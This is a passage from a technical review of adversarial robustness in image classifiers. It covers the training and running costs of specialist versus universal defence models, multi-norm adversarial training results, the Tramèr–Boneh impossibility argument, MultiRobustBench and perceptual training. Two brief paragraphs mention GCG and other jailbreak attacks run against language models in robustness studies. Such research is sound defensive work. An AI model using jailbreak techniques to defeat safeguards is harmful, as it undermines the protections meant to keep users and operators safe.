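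Fine-tuning also shortens training for specialists, which weakens the case for a universal model. Three epochs of fine-tuning against l1 alone took the l-infinity version of WideResNet-70-16 to 70.2% accuracy against l1 attacks, nearly ten points above the best l1 result published until then. Three epochs against l2 gave 80.0%, compared with 81.7% for a network trained against l2 from the start. An operator could therefore train one ResNet-18 against l-infinity for 80 epochs, then fine-tune one copy against l1 and another against l2 for three epochs each. By Croce and Hein's timings, training all three specialists would take about 3.6 hours, the same as training one E-AT model from scratch.

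However, the order matters. The l2 network reached only 58.5% when turned into an l-infinity specialist, compared with 65.6% for the network trained against l-infinity from the start.

### Adversarial training compared with ordinary training

All of these designs except the diffusion purifiers depend on adversarial training, whose cost relative to ordinary training varies considerably. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, timed a ResNet-50 on an RTX 4090D graphics processor. An ordinary epoch took 19.25 seconds and an epoch with 20 attack steps took 123.85 seconds, or 6.4 times as long. This is less than the 21 times suggested by counting passes through the network, probably because an ordinary epoch includes work that attack steps skip, such as loading images and computing gradients for the weights. They also found that ordinary training could replace adversarial training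 in the first 10 to 30 of 100 epochs, saving 8% to 25% of the time with little or no loss of robustness.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) gives a higher ratio for a small network. Its timings imply that an ordinary epoch takes about 5.5 seconds and each attack step adds about 2.6 seconds, so training with 40 steps would take about 20 times as long as ordinary training. The method it proposes takes 12.7 seconds per epoch, about as long as an epoch with three attack steps. Neither that method nor the standard one it replaces kept useful accuracy at the l-infinity limit researchers normally use for MNIST.

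With bigger models, developers mostly reduce computation by taking fewer adversarial steps. *Generalist++* (2025) used three steps instead of ten on ImageNet and attributes the rarity of adversarial training at that scale to the computation it requires. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) used two steps for a 20-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), one adversarial step increased theoretical computation by about 66% but measured time by much less.

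Training can still take a lot of computing time. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports training robust versions of CLIP on A100 processors. The smaller version took about 10 hours on one processor, and the larger took six days on four, or 576 processor-hours. Captioning the training pictures with the larger of two captioning models took another 480 processor-hours. Training six specialists of the larger size would take nearly 3,500 processor-hours, so the choice between N·T and k·T matters at this scale.

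Training on a weak attack to save money can leave a model vulnerable to stronger ones. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much adversarial training language models used as spam filters need before GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose misleading text, succeeds less than 10% of the time. Larger models needed less computation relative to their original training. But no model trained on a weaker attack, which inserts random text, reached the target, and GCG still succeeded at least 15% to 35% of the time.

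In 2019 and 2020, researchers tried to make adversarial training use nearly as little compute as ordinary training. One method reused the attack's gradients to update the weights, and another took a single FGSM step from a random starting point. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) explains that single-step training can suddenly collapse, leaving the network with FGSM training's usual weakness to PGD, because the network has learned to handle steps of only one size.

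To prevent the collapse, Teymourian and colleagues vary the step size. Their method compares the gradients before and after the step, both of which training computes anyway. If the two agree, the loss is close to a straight line in that region and the next batch can take larger steps; otherwise, the steps shrink. They report that this prevented the collapse on every dataset and network they tried, with the same settings throughout. An operator who trusts such a method could cut T to about a fifth of its ten-step value.

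Adding computation to training is an inefficient way to improve robustness. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation improved adversarial training less than it improved ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching human robustness on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ operations with the methods of the time, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 processors.

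### A worked example

Suppose an operator classifies small images and knows of four perturbation types at the start of the year. One new type appears after four months and another after eight. The operator runs four specialist models, then five, then six, which averages five over the year, so M is 5.

It helps to measure everything in forward passes, since answering one query with one model takes exactly one. According to *RanAT4BIE* (2025), a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes. An attack step therefore costs three, and ten attack steps plus the weight update cost 33. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and 80 epochs,

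T = 33 × 50,000 × 80 = 132 million forward passes.

This is slightly too high, because an attack step does not need gradients for the weights. The other assumptions are:

- All the models are the same size, and every specialist runs on every query.
- A sampled universal model needs no more epochs for six types than for one, so k stays at 1. If the operator runs every attack, k equals the number of known types.
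- An update costs a tenth of T, in line with the 10-epoch updates of Dai and colleagues, who trained for 100 epochs first.
- Re-testing means running 100 attack steps on 10,000 pictures for every known type, which is 3 million forward passes per type for one model.

Specialists take more computation to re-test because an attack on the combined system has to pass through all of them. After the first new attack, the operator tests five specialists against five attack types, which takes 5 × 5 × 3 million = 75 million passes. After the second, it takes 6 × 6 × 3 million = 108 million. The number of passes grows with the square of the number of specialists.

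The year's computation, in millions of forward passes, comes to:

| Design | Training | Re-testing | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 792 | 183 | 5Q |
| Universal, retrained on every attack | 1,980 | 33 | Q |
| Universal, retrained on sampled attacks | 396 | 33 | Q |
| Universal, trained once on sampled attacks | 132 | 6 | Q |
| One updated model, sampled attacks | 158 | 33 | Q |

Running five models instead of one adds four passes to every query. Above 198 million queries a year, or about 540,000 a day, these extra passes use more compute in a year than training all the specialists, which takes the equivalent of 792 million passes.

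The size of the network has no effect on this threshold, because a bigger network makes training and queries more expensive in the same proportion. The training method and the number of pictures do affect it:

| Case | Queries per day |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten attack steps | 540,000 |
| The same, in the second year | 120,000 |
| CIFAR-10, one attack step | 99,000 |
| ImageNet, three attack steps, 100 epochs | 6.3 million |

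The second year's threshold is lower because the operator trains only two new specialists but runs seven on average. Real thresholds are probably even lower because a processor handles large batches of training pictures more efficiently than queries that arrive one at a time.

Specialists are cheaper than a universal model that the operator retrains from scratch on every attack, up to about 710,000 queries a day. They cost more than a universal model trained on sampled attacks at any level of traffic, whether the operator retrains or updates that model. Fine-tuning the specialists from a shared starting model would remove most of their extra training cost, but they would still cost more to run and re-test.

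The assumption that k stays at 1 is the most likely to be wrong. With six types, a sampled model trains on each one in only about a sixth of its batches, so it may need more epochs to learn them all.

### The same example in dollars

Meyers (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calculates the cost of computation by multiplying the hourly price of the hardware by the time it runs. In December 2023, the V100 that Croce and Hein used cost $2.55 an hour on Google's cloud. At that price, the training in the example costs about $51 for the six specialists, $128 for the most expensive universal model and $10 for the updated one.

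These sums are tiny compared with almost any loss from an attack. If an unanswered attack costs the operator more than about $120 a day, shortening D by one day saves more than the difference in training cost between the designs. For a small classifier, faster repair is therefore a much better reason to update one model than cheaper training. Even so, the repair may not be much faster, because training may take minutes while noticing the attack takes weeks.

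Meyers also compares the defender's effort with the attacker's, dividing the training time per picture by the expected attack time until the model fails. If the ratio is above 1, Meyers considers the model broken, by analogy with a cipher that takes less work to crack than to use. Training often took longer per picture than attacking did, and the attacks needed only 100 pictures to succeed, whereas training needed tens of thousands. Cheaper hardware made little difference to accuracy, so an operator might save money by using an L4 processor, which cost $0.81 an hour, instead of a V100.

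This ratio is of limited use for choosing a design. It leaves out what a successful attack is worth, and a defender can spread the training cost over millions of queries. The tests also gave the attacker full access to the model, which makes attacks faster.

In another experiment in the thesis, Meyers and two co-authors repeatedly added attacked examples to the training set of a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, and retrained it. Training time rose steadily over 20 rounds, as it did when Dai and colleagues replayed every known attack.

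### What robustness costs on ordinary inputs

The cost model so far leaves out mistakes on unaltered inputs, which may well be the largest item. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, weigh these mistakes against the attacks that a robust model stops. If every mistake costs the same, and training costs nothing extra, a robust model pays for itself when

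p × (accuracy of the ordinary model) > z

where p is the share of inputs that are attacks and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. With an ordinary model that is 95% accurate and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

Even this is generous to the robust model, because the formula makes it as accurate on attacked inputs as on clean ones. If r is its robust accuracy instead, and the ordinary model fails under every attack, the condition becomes

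p × r > (1 − p) × z

Croce and Hein's ordinary ResNet-18 is 94.4% accurate on clean pictures and the E-AT version is 81.9% accurate, so z is 12.5 points. With r at 42.4%, attacks would have to make up about 23% of all pictures before the E-AT version made fewer mistakes than the ordinary one. If only 1% are attacks, the E-AT version is the better choice only if a mistake on an attacked picture does at least 29 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That could easily be true of a fraud detector, but it is less likely for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

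At 540,000 queries a day, the same loss of accuracy causes about 67,000 extra mistakes on clean pictures. If each mistake costs a tenth of a cent, one day's mistakes cost more than training all six specialists, so an operator comparing designs should look at clean accuracy before training time.

Robust training does not always lower clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) tests a model that predicts which borrowers will default. The model's score measures how reliably it ranks risky borrowers above safe ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Adversarial training raised the score from 0.735 to 0.743 on ordinary data and from 0.658 to 0.666 under the PGD attack. The attack lowered the score by 0.077 with or without adversarial training, so the training did not make the ranking harder to disturb. Under attack, the training did make the predicted probabilities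 more accurate and reduce the lender's expected losses.

### Costs missing from the published figures

Published training times often leave out part of the work. Unusually, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) states what it leaves out. Its estimate of training computation excludes failed early runs and all testing against attacks, some of which took far more computation than an ordinary test.

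Testing language models can take a lot of compute. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), one GCG run over 200 harmful requests took 3 to 10 processor-hours, and two other jailbreak methods took 0.5 to 1 each. Running all three with ten random seeds, as the paper does, takes 40 to 120 processor-hours for one model. Training the smaller robust CLIP took about 10 processor-hours, on a faster processor.

Staff time is probably the biggest gap in the published costs. Neither Croce and Hein nor Meyers reports how many hours people spent choosing settings, writing new attacks or checking results. Raff and colleagues cite a survey in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models, but they give no hours either. In the worked example, one day of an engineer's work could easily cost more than all the training. Six specialised models may need more of that work than one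 universal model, or the universal model may need more because an update has to preserve its robustness to five earlier attacks.

The sources also give no measured values for D, the length of time an attack goes unanswered, or L, the daily loss it causes. Croce and Hein's eight minutes of fine-tuning is only the last part of D, which also includes the time taken to notice the attack, work out how it operates and write a version to train on.

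## How much robustness a single model gives up

A defender who knows every attack in advance can train one model on all of them. If that model is less robust than the specialists, the gap must come from making one model resist several attacks at once. Tramèr and Boneh proved that a large gap is unavoidable for one artificial kind of data, but they measured a much smaller gap on real images.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

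Each input in the artificial data is a list of numbers, called features, with a label y that is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

- The strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- The weak features, x₁ to x_d, each equal yη plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because η is small, a single weak feature reveals almost nothing about the label, but the sum of thousands reveals a lot.

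An l-infinity attacker may change every feature by up to 2η. An l1 attacker may make changes that add up to 2.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, η is 0.02, and the strong feature is correct 95% of the time. The l-infinity limit is then 0.04.

One classifier uses only the sign of the strong feature. The l-infinity attacker can move that feature from 1 to 0.96, which doesn't change its sign, so accuracy stays at 95%. The l1 attacker can use its whole budget on the strong feature and move it from 1 to −1, which reduces accuracy to 0%.

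Another classifier adds up the weak features and uses the sign of the total. For an input labelled +1, the total averages 10,000 × 0.02 = 200, with a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, so it is positive 97.7% of the time. The l1 attacker can lower the total by 2, which leaves accuracy at 97.6%. The l-infinity attacker can lower each of the 10,000 features by 0.04, which lowers the total by 400. The total then averages −200 and is positive 2.3% of the time.

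| Classifier | Accuracy under l-infinity (%) | Accuracy under l1 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Weak features only | 2.3 | 97.6 | 49.9 |
| Whichever suits the attack | 95 | 97.6 | 96.3 |

The last row describes a system that somebody tells which attack it faces. Without that information, no classifier can average more than 50%.

### Why the average cannot exceed 50%

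The proof rests on two attacked inputs that look the same:

- An input labelled +1, after the l-infinity attack. The strong feature is usually +1, and the weak features now average −0.02.
- An input labelled −1, after the l1 attack has reversed the strong feature. The strong feature is again usually +1, and the weak features average −0.02 because nobody touched them.

The two are statistically identical, so a classifier must treat them alike, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Let p be the share of such inputs that the classifier labels +1. Let q be the share it labels +1 when the features are the other way round, with the strong one pointing to −1 and the weak ones to +1. Then

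accuracy under l-infinity = ½(1 + p − q)

accuracy under l1 = ½(1 + q − p)

and the two always add up to 1. An attacker who chooses changes more cleverly can only lower the sum. The l1 attacker in the example does this by reversing the strong feature only when it is correct, which is why the first classifier scores 0% rather than 5%.

The theorem covers every rule that turns an input into a label, including a set of specialists with a router, because the router also sees only the altered input. It therefore limits combined specialists and a single merged model equally, although Gong and colleagues cite it as a reason to combine specialists rather than merge them.

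Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for l-infinity changes and small rotations or shifts. The attacker can hide the strong feature among the weak ones by moving it to any of N positions. The average error is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks as 1/√N. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 49.

### What the theorem leaves open

The conflict depends on how much each attacker may change the input. If the l1 attacker's changes totalled less than 1, they could not reverse the strong feature, and the first classifier would keep 95% accuracy under both attacks. If the l-infinity limit were 0.01 instead of 0.04, the weak-feature total would still average 100, and the second classifier would be 84.1% accurate under the l-infinity attack and 97.6% accurate under the l1 attack.

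Real pictures may not contain this kind of conflict at all. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their data is much simpler than real data. They suggest only that current networks are vulnerable because the networks learn superficial patterns that resemble this simple data in some ways.

The theorem also concerns perturbation types, and attack algorithms that share a type, such as FGSM and PGD, need not conflict. Five of Zhang and colleagues' six attacks shared one l-infinity limit, so the theorem cannot explain most of the gap between their universal and specialised purifiers.

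### The gap on digits and photographs

To measure the conflict on real pictures, Tramèr and Boneh trained one specialist for each perturbation type and compared them with single models trained on several types. If a single model matched every specialist, its union accuracy could be no higher than the weakest specialist's score. It would reach that ceiling only if every picture it misclassified under the other attacks was also misclassified under the attack with the lowest accuracy. The table shows how close the best single models came, in per cent.

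| Pictures and perturbation types | Union accuracy | Ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and l1 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and rotations or shifts | 65.7 | 71.0 | 5.3 |
| MNIST, l-infinity and rotations or shifts | 83.8 | 91.4 | 7.6 |
| MNIST, l-infinity, l2 and l1 | 52.4 | 71.8 | 19.4 |

Tramèr and Boneh estimate that covering several attack types usually adds 5 to 10 percentage points of error. The CIFAR-10 model trained on l-infinity and l1 attacks scored 65.7% against l-infinity and 62.5% against l1. Its union accuracy, the share of pictures it classified correctly under both attacks, was 61.1%, so it classified only 1.4% of the pictures correctly under l1 but not under l-infinity. It classified most pictures correctly under either both attacks or neither.

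The CIFAR-10 models trained on several types of attack also reached 100% accuracy on their training images. They lost accuracy only on new images, which suggests that they had partly memorised the training set and that more data might help.

### Why training failed on MNIST

The 19-point gap on MNIST came partly from a flaw in training. Most pixels in these images are background, with a value of 0. A network trained against l-infinity changes of up to 0.3 learns to ignore values below about 0.3, which makes most of an l-infinity attacker's changes useless.

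An l1 or l2 attacker can push a few pixels past that threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so a gradient-based attack has no signal for which pixels to push. Researchers call this gradient masking. The l-infinity specialist kept 78.1% accuracy under l2 PGD but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses the classifier's predictions instead of its gradients.

Models trained on all three attack types also learned to mask their gradients. This blocked the gradient-based attacks used in training, so training seemed to succeed even though other l1 and l2 attacks still worked. The l2 specialist, by contrast, was slightly less accurate than the l-infinity specialist under l2 PGD, at 74.7%, but its accuracy was still 71.8% when the attacker could choose among all the l2 attacks in the test.

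### Attacks that mix two types

Union accuracy assumes that the attacker picks one type of attack for each picture. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who combines two types, using a share β of the limit on one and 1 − β of the limit on the other. If β is 0.5, for example, the attacker can rotate a picture by up to 15 degrees instead of 30 and then add l-infinity noise up to half the usual limit.

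An attacker gains nothing by mixing two norms against a linear classifier. If the full l-infinity attack can lower the score of the correct class by A and the full l1 attack can lower it by B, a mixture that uses a fraction β of the l-infinity budget and 1 − β of the l1 budget can lower it by at most βA + (1 − β)B, which never exceeds the larger of A and B. The result was almost the same for neural networks on CIFAR-10, where mixing the two norms reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

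Mixing noise with rotations did more damage, reducing accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, although the models had trained on both types of attack. A model trained on every type may therefore still be vulnerable to combinations of them.

### Choosing the type at every step

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, tried to close the gap with a better training attack, multi steepest descent (MSD). The "max" strategy runs a separate attack for each type and compares the results only at the end. MSD builds one perturbation and reconsiders the type at every step:

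1. It computes the gradient for the current altered picture.
2. It works out the most damaging small step under each norm. For a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), the l-infinity step moves all three pixels by the same amount, the l2 step moves them in proportion to the gradient, and the basic l1 step moves only the first.
3. It pulls each of the three resulting pictures back inside the limit for its own type.
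4. It keeps the one with the highest loss and starts again from there.

On MNIST, MSD reached a union accuracy of 58.4% over the three norms, compared with 42.1% for "max". The MSD model relied less on thresholds in its first layer, which probably explains why it resisted gradient-free attacks better. MSD was also easier to tune. About 40% of the MSD training settings that Maini and colleagues tried gave more than 50% accuracy, while only 10% of the "max" settings gave more than 40%.

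The 16-point gain partly reflects a weak baseline. Tramèr and Boneh had reported 52.4% for their "max" model at the same limits, though they tested it with a different set of attacks. MSD also still gave up robustness compared with the specialised models, mostly under l-infinity, where it scored 62.7% and the specialist scored 90.3%. It came within 1.3 points of the l2 specialist and 5 points of the l1 specialist.

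On CIFAR-10, MSD reached 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for "avg" and 34.9% for "max". In Croce and Hein's later tests on the same type of network, however, "max" did as well as MSD.

On CIFAR-10, the single MSD model scored only 2.7 points below the l-infinity specialist and 2.7 points above the l2 specialist. It beat the l1 specialist by 45 points, because that specialist resisted l1 PGD reasonably well but scored only 7.9% once the test included attacks that do not use gradients. Liu and colleagues' l1 specialist did equally badly.

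### Larger networks and more data

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) attacked each training picture with both l-infinity and l1 changes and trained on the worse result. For pictures the model still labelled correctly under l-infinity, they added a penalty that kept its l1 outputs close to its l-infinity outputs. They also trained briefly on clean pictures in each round and kept the part of the resulting weight changes that agreed with those from adversarial training.

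A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 44.6% union accuracy under AutoAttack. This is 0.6 points higher than the 2019 "max" strategy, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. The model's clean accuracy was 81.2%, compared with 84.2% for an l-infinity specialist.

Bigger networks with extra training images do better. WideResNet-70-16, with 70 layers and 16 times the width of the basic design, reached 53.3%, but specialists of that size have improved even more. The table compares each general model with specialists on the same kind of network. All figures are percentages, and all the specialist figures except 47.4% come from Croce and Hein.

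| Perturbation type | ResNet-18, specialist | ResNet-18, general | WideResNet-70-16, specialist | WideResNet-70-16, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 47.4 | 46.0 | 65.6 | 54.7 |
| l2 | 68.7 | 65.8 | 81.7 | 74.6 |
| l1 | – | 48.3 | 70.2 | 57.9 |

The l-infinity gap grew from 1.4 to 10.9 points, and the l2 gap from 2.9 to 7.1. Part of the difference may come from training, because Jiang and Singh fine-tuned the large model from an l-infinity specialist and trained the small one from scratch. But a fine-tuned ResNet-18 scored 45.5% under l-infinity, only half a point below the one trained from scratch, so fine-tuning probably does not explain most of the difference. More capacity and data have made general models more robust but have not narrowed the gap with specialists.

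Extra training images seem to help more than a larger network. Croce and Hein's E-AT brought a WideResNet-28-10 to 46.4% union accuracy without extra images. In Jiang and Singh's tests, a network of the same size reached 50.5% after fine-tuning with E-AT when its earlier training had included extra images. The larger WideResNet-70-16 scored only 1.1 points higher. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also found that more training images reduced errors under multi-norm attacks.

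Jiang and Singh's best result on ImageNet was 29.1%, with a small transformer. For a ResNet-50, they reported 20.9% with RAMP and 17.8% with E-AT. But Croce and Hein had reported 21.7% for E-AT on the same type of network, so RAMP's lead over E-AT on ResNet-50 is uncertain.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer training methods have brought small gains. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compared six ways of training a single CIFAR-10 model on attacks under several norms and some non-norm attacks. Average robust accuracy ranged from 51.2% to 52.1% across the six. A model without multi-attack training averaged 33.5%, so training on several attacks mattered far more than the choice of method.

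*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty that makes the weights in the network's last layer less correlated, which made ordinary adversarial training take roughly 20% longer. Combined with RAMP, it gave the following union accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with an l1 limit of 12 in both rows.

| l-infinity limit | l2 limit | E-AT | "max" | RAMP | RAMP with S2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.5 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 59.1 | 59.9 |
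| 8/255 | 1.5 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 37.1 | 37.5 |

The improvement over RAMP is less than a point in either setting. E-AT does badly in the second row because it never trains on l2 changes, which are the hardest of the three at that limit. In both rows, union accuracy is within about a tenth of a point of accuracy under the hardest type of attack alone, so almost every picture that survives that attack also survives the others. A defender could therefore get most of the available improvement by working on that one type.

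The largest recent gain comes from a mixture of experts. *Robust CurveMoE* reports union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 15.21% and 35.84% for MSD. The mixture also scores higher than MSD on clean pictures and under each of the three norms. Combining models with different strengths can therefore work better than training one model as a compromise, though the mixture still misclassifies most attacked pictures.

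Some published scores overstate robustness. *Generalist++* uses "union" for the average of l-infinity and l2 accuracy, which is usually higher than true union accuracy. Rankings based on a single norm can also mislead. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and found that their accuracy under the most damaging norm was on average 23.5 points below their l-infinity accuracy. A highly ranked model may therefore be, in effect, an l-infinity specialist.

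### Telling the model how strong the attack is

Even within one perturbation type, a network trained for the strongest attacks can cover weaker ones only with some loss of accuracy. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate networks for l-infinity limits of 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 scored 84.1% on clean images, compared with 95.1% for the ordinary network. Against attacks at 2/255 it scored 75.8%, compared with 79.3% for the network trained at that level.

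Their threat conditional network (TCN) takes the attack limit ε as a second input. A small added network turns ε into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel, one of the parallel sets of features inside the classifier. It then changes the features F(x) to

(1 + Γ(ε)) · F(x) + B(ε)

Training samples a different ε for each attack, so one set of weights learns to behave like several specialised models. On a ResNet-18, the method adds 4.6% more parameters and less than 0.1% more computation per image.

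The table compares TCN with the five specialists, each tested at the level it was trained for, under 20-step PGD. The averages cover all five levels, including clean images, and all figures are percentages.

| Pictures, network | Specialists, average | TCN, average | Specialist at 8/255 | TCN at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.0 | 74.7 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 75.9 | 76.2 | 45.1 | 46.6 |
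| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 47.3 | 46.6 | 20.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 | 22.2 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 48.2 | 45.7 | 36.8 | 34.0 |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 39.6 | 21.8 |

Hou and Liu's claim that TCN matches or surpasses the full set of specialists holds on CIFAR-10. TCN comes close on CIFAR-100 but falls well short on TinyImageNet, where the gap is wider for the larger network.

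The method was also tested on a classifier of news articles, under an attack that swaps words for others with similar meanings. TCN averaged 50.8% over six attack strengths. The model trained only at the greatest strength averaged 51.3%, so conditioning gave no overall advantage.

The image experiments cover only l-infinity perturbations, so they do not show whether conditioning could resolve conflicts between norms. They also require the operator to know the strength of each attack. If the operator sets ε to 0 but the attack strength is 8/255, TCN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 falls to 11.7%.

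Keeping ε at 8/255 for every picture avoids that risk. The same network then averages 73.1% over the five levels, only 1.5 points less than when it receives the true level and 3.3 points more than the specialist trained at 8/255. But clean accuracy falls from 93.9% to 87.4%.

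## Whether defences hold against attacks they were not built for

A universal defence model saves the most if it also stops attacks it was not trained on, because the operator then avoids the cost of more training and the days of exposure while that training runs. Whether it stops them depends on what is new about the attack: the algorithm, the type of change to the input, or the attacker's knowledge of the defence.

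### A new algorithm for a known type of change

Suppose a defender has trained a model against a set of changes S, such as all l-infinity changes up to 8/255. Write L_S for the model's loss when the attacker finds the most damaging change in S for every picture. If a new attack stays within a set T that lies inside S, then

L_T ≤ L_S

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) call an attack foreseen if it only makes changes within S, the set of changes the defence was built to resist, even if the attack's algorithm is new. A new algorithm can do no more harm than the worst change in S.

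This protects the defender only if L_S really is low. PGD only approximates the worst change, but the approximation seems to be good. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD and tested it with AutoAttack's four algorithms, one of which does not use gradients. The model kept 47.47% accuracy. They then let the attacker choose between the original l-infinity changes and one other kind, with these results:

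| Changes allowed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| l-infinity up to 8/255, as in training | 47.47 |
| The same, or colour changes (ReColor) | 47.47 |
| The same, or l-infinity up to 12/255 | 28.09 |
| The same, or l2 up to 1 | 24.94 |
| The same, or slight bending of the picture (StAdv) | 4.38 |
| Any of these | 2.48 |

The defence still classified nearly half the pictures correctly against four algorithms that searched the set of changes it was trained on, but fewer than one in twenty against a single type of change it was not trained on. An operator who trains on a strong attack therefore has little reason to train another specialist for each new algorithm that searches the same set. The DeepFool result fits this pattern, since specialists trained on other algorithms did about as well as the universal purifier.

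Training on a weak attack does not protect a model against stronger ones, as Mądry and colleagues showed with networks trained on FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in published defences that combine adversarial training with another technique. Many of these defences were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training did not reliably find input changes that fooled the model.

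### MultiRobustBench and new types of change

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues built MultiRobustBench to measure how well models withstand types of change they did not train on. They tested 16 published CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, a total of 2,880 tests. Three types use the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms, two move pixels around (StAdv and elastic), two exploit JPEG compression and one changes colours. The ninth limits LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to a person. The top-ranked models had trained on at most 12% of these attacks.

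The benchmark scores each model against a specialised defender, using what it calls the competitiveness ratio:

100 × (the model's accuracy under the attack) / (the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack)

MultiRobustBench ranks models by the ratio of their accuracy to a specialist's, expressed as a percentage. If the specialist keeps 60% accuracy and the tested model keeps 30%, the ratio is 50. There are two rankings, one by a model's average ratio and one by its lowest.

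The best average in the 2023 paper was 67.76, but the best score in the worst-case ranking was 3.30. The 3.3% that Dai, Xiang and colleagues cite is therefore a share of the specialist's accuracy, and the model's own accuracy must be lower. If the specialist's accuracy were 60%, the model's would be about 2%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The attack could be resisted, since a small network trained on it did about 30 times as well. This is a strong argument for a specialist or an update when the operator already knows about the attack.

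The average scores also favour general models less than one might expect. The top model was trained on three norms and had extra real images. Close behind, with 65.44, was a model trained only on l2 changes but with a million synthetic images. It beat a three-norm model of the same size that had no extra images and scored 63.54.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues found no easy way to raise the lowest score. Extra data raised the average but left the lowest score about the same. Longer training also raised the average but reduced the lowest score, because the models became more vulnerable to elastic attacks. The two smaller networks they tried generally did better than the two larger ones.

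Later results have not closed the gap. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* reports average scores between 51.89 and 61.87 for its method on four networks, but no worst-case scores. The method's main advantage is that training takes less computation. On one network it scored 61.05 with 52.4 petaFLOPs of training (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations), while an older method scored 63.54 with 621 petaFLOPs. However, the newer method fine-tunes a model that is already robust, so the 52.4 petaFLOPs may not include that model's original training. In 2026, *Auto-ART* still ranked robustness to the worst of several attacks as the most important open problem in the field.

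The same bandit paper shows that the choice of training attack affects how well robustness carries over to other attacks. Its experiments fine-tuned an l-infinity-robust model on one attack at a time. Training on norm attacks improved robustness to most non-norm attacks, such as simulated snow and wood textures, but training on most non-norm attacks made the model less robust to norm attacks. Among the norm attacks, l-infinity training improved robustness to l2, while l2 training reduced robustness to l-infinity.

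### Training on how different a picture looks

The two models with the best worst-case scores both use perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, designed for attacks that nobody has listed in advance. They wanted to train against every change that a person would not notice. No formula describes that set exactly, so they approximate it with LPIPS, which compares two pictures inside a neural network:

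d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) lists the outputs of the network's layers, rescaled for the layers' different sizes. The trainer then solves the usual min-max problem over all pictures x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

To check whether LPIPS distance matches what people see, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across about 14,000 answers, the share of "different" answers for each attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the LPIPS distance computed by AlexNet, an older image classifier. Norms match human judgement much less well, because they assign very different distances to changes that are equally hard to see. An l2 limit loose enough to cover every attack type would also allow drastic changes to the pixels, and a model trained on those would perform poorly. LPIPS gives equally visible changes similar distances, so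 one moderate limit covers most attack types.

### Penalising variation in the outputs

The top model in the worst-case ranking adds variation regularisation, a method from Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal that works with any form of adversarial training. It was a forerunner of the penalty that Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues later used for continual updates, but it compares two altered pictures with each other, not with the clean one:

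V(S) = average of max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂

where x₁ and x₂ are any two versions of a picture that S permits, and h gives the network's outputs. The trainer adds λ·V(S) to the loss.

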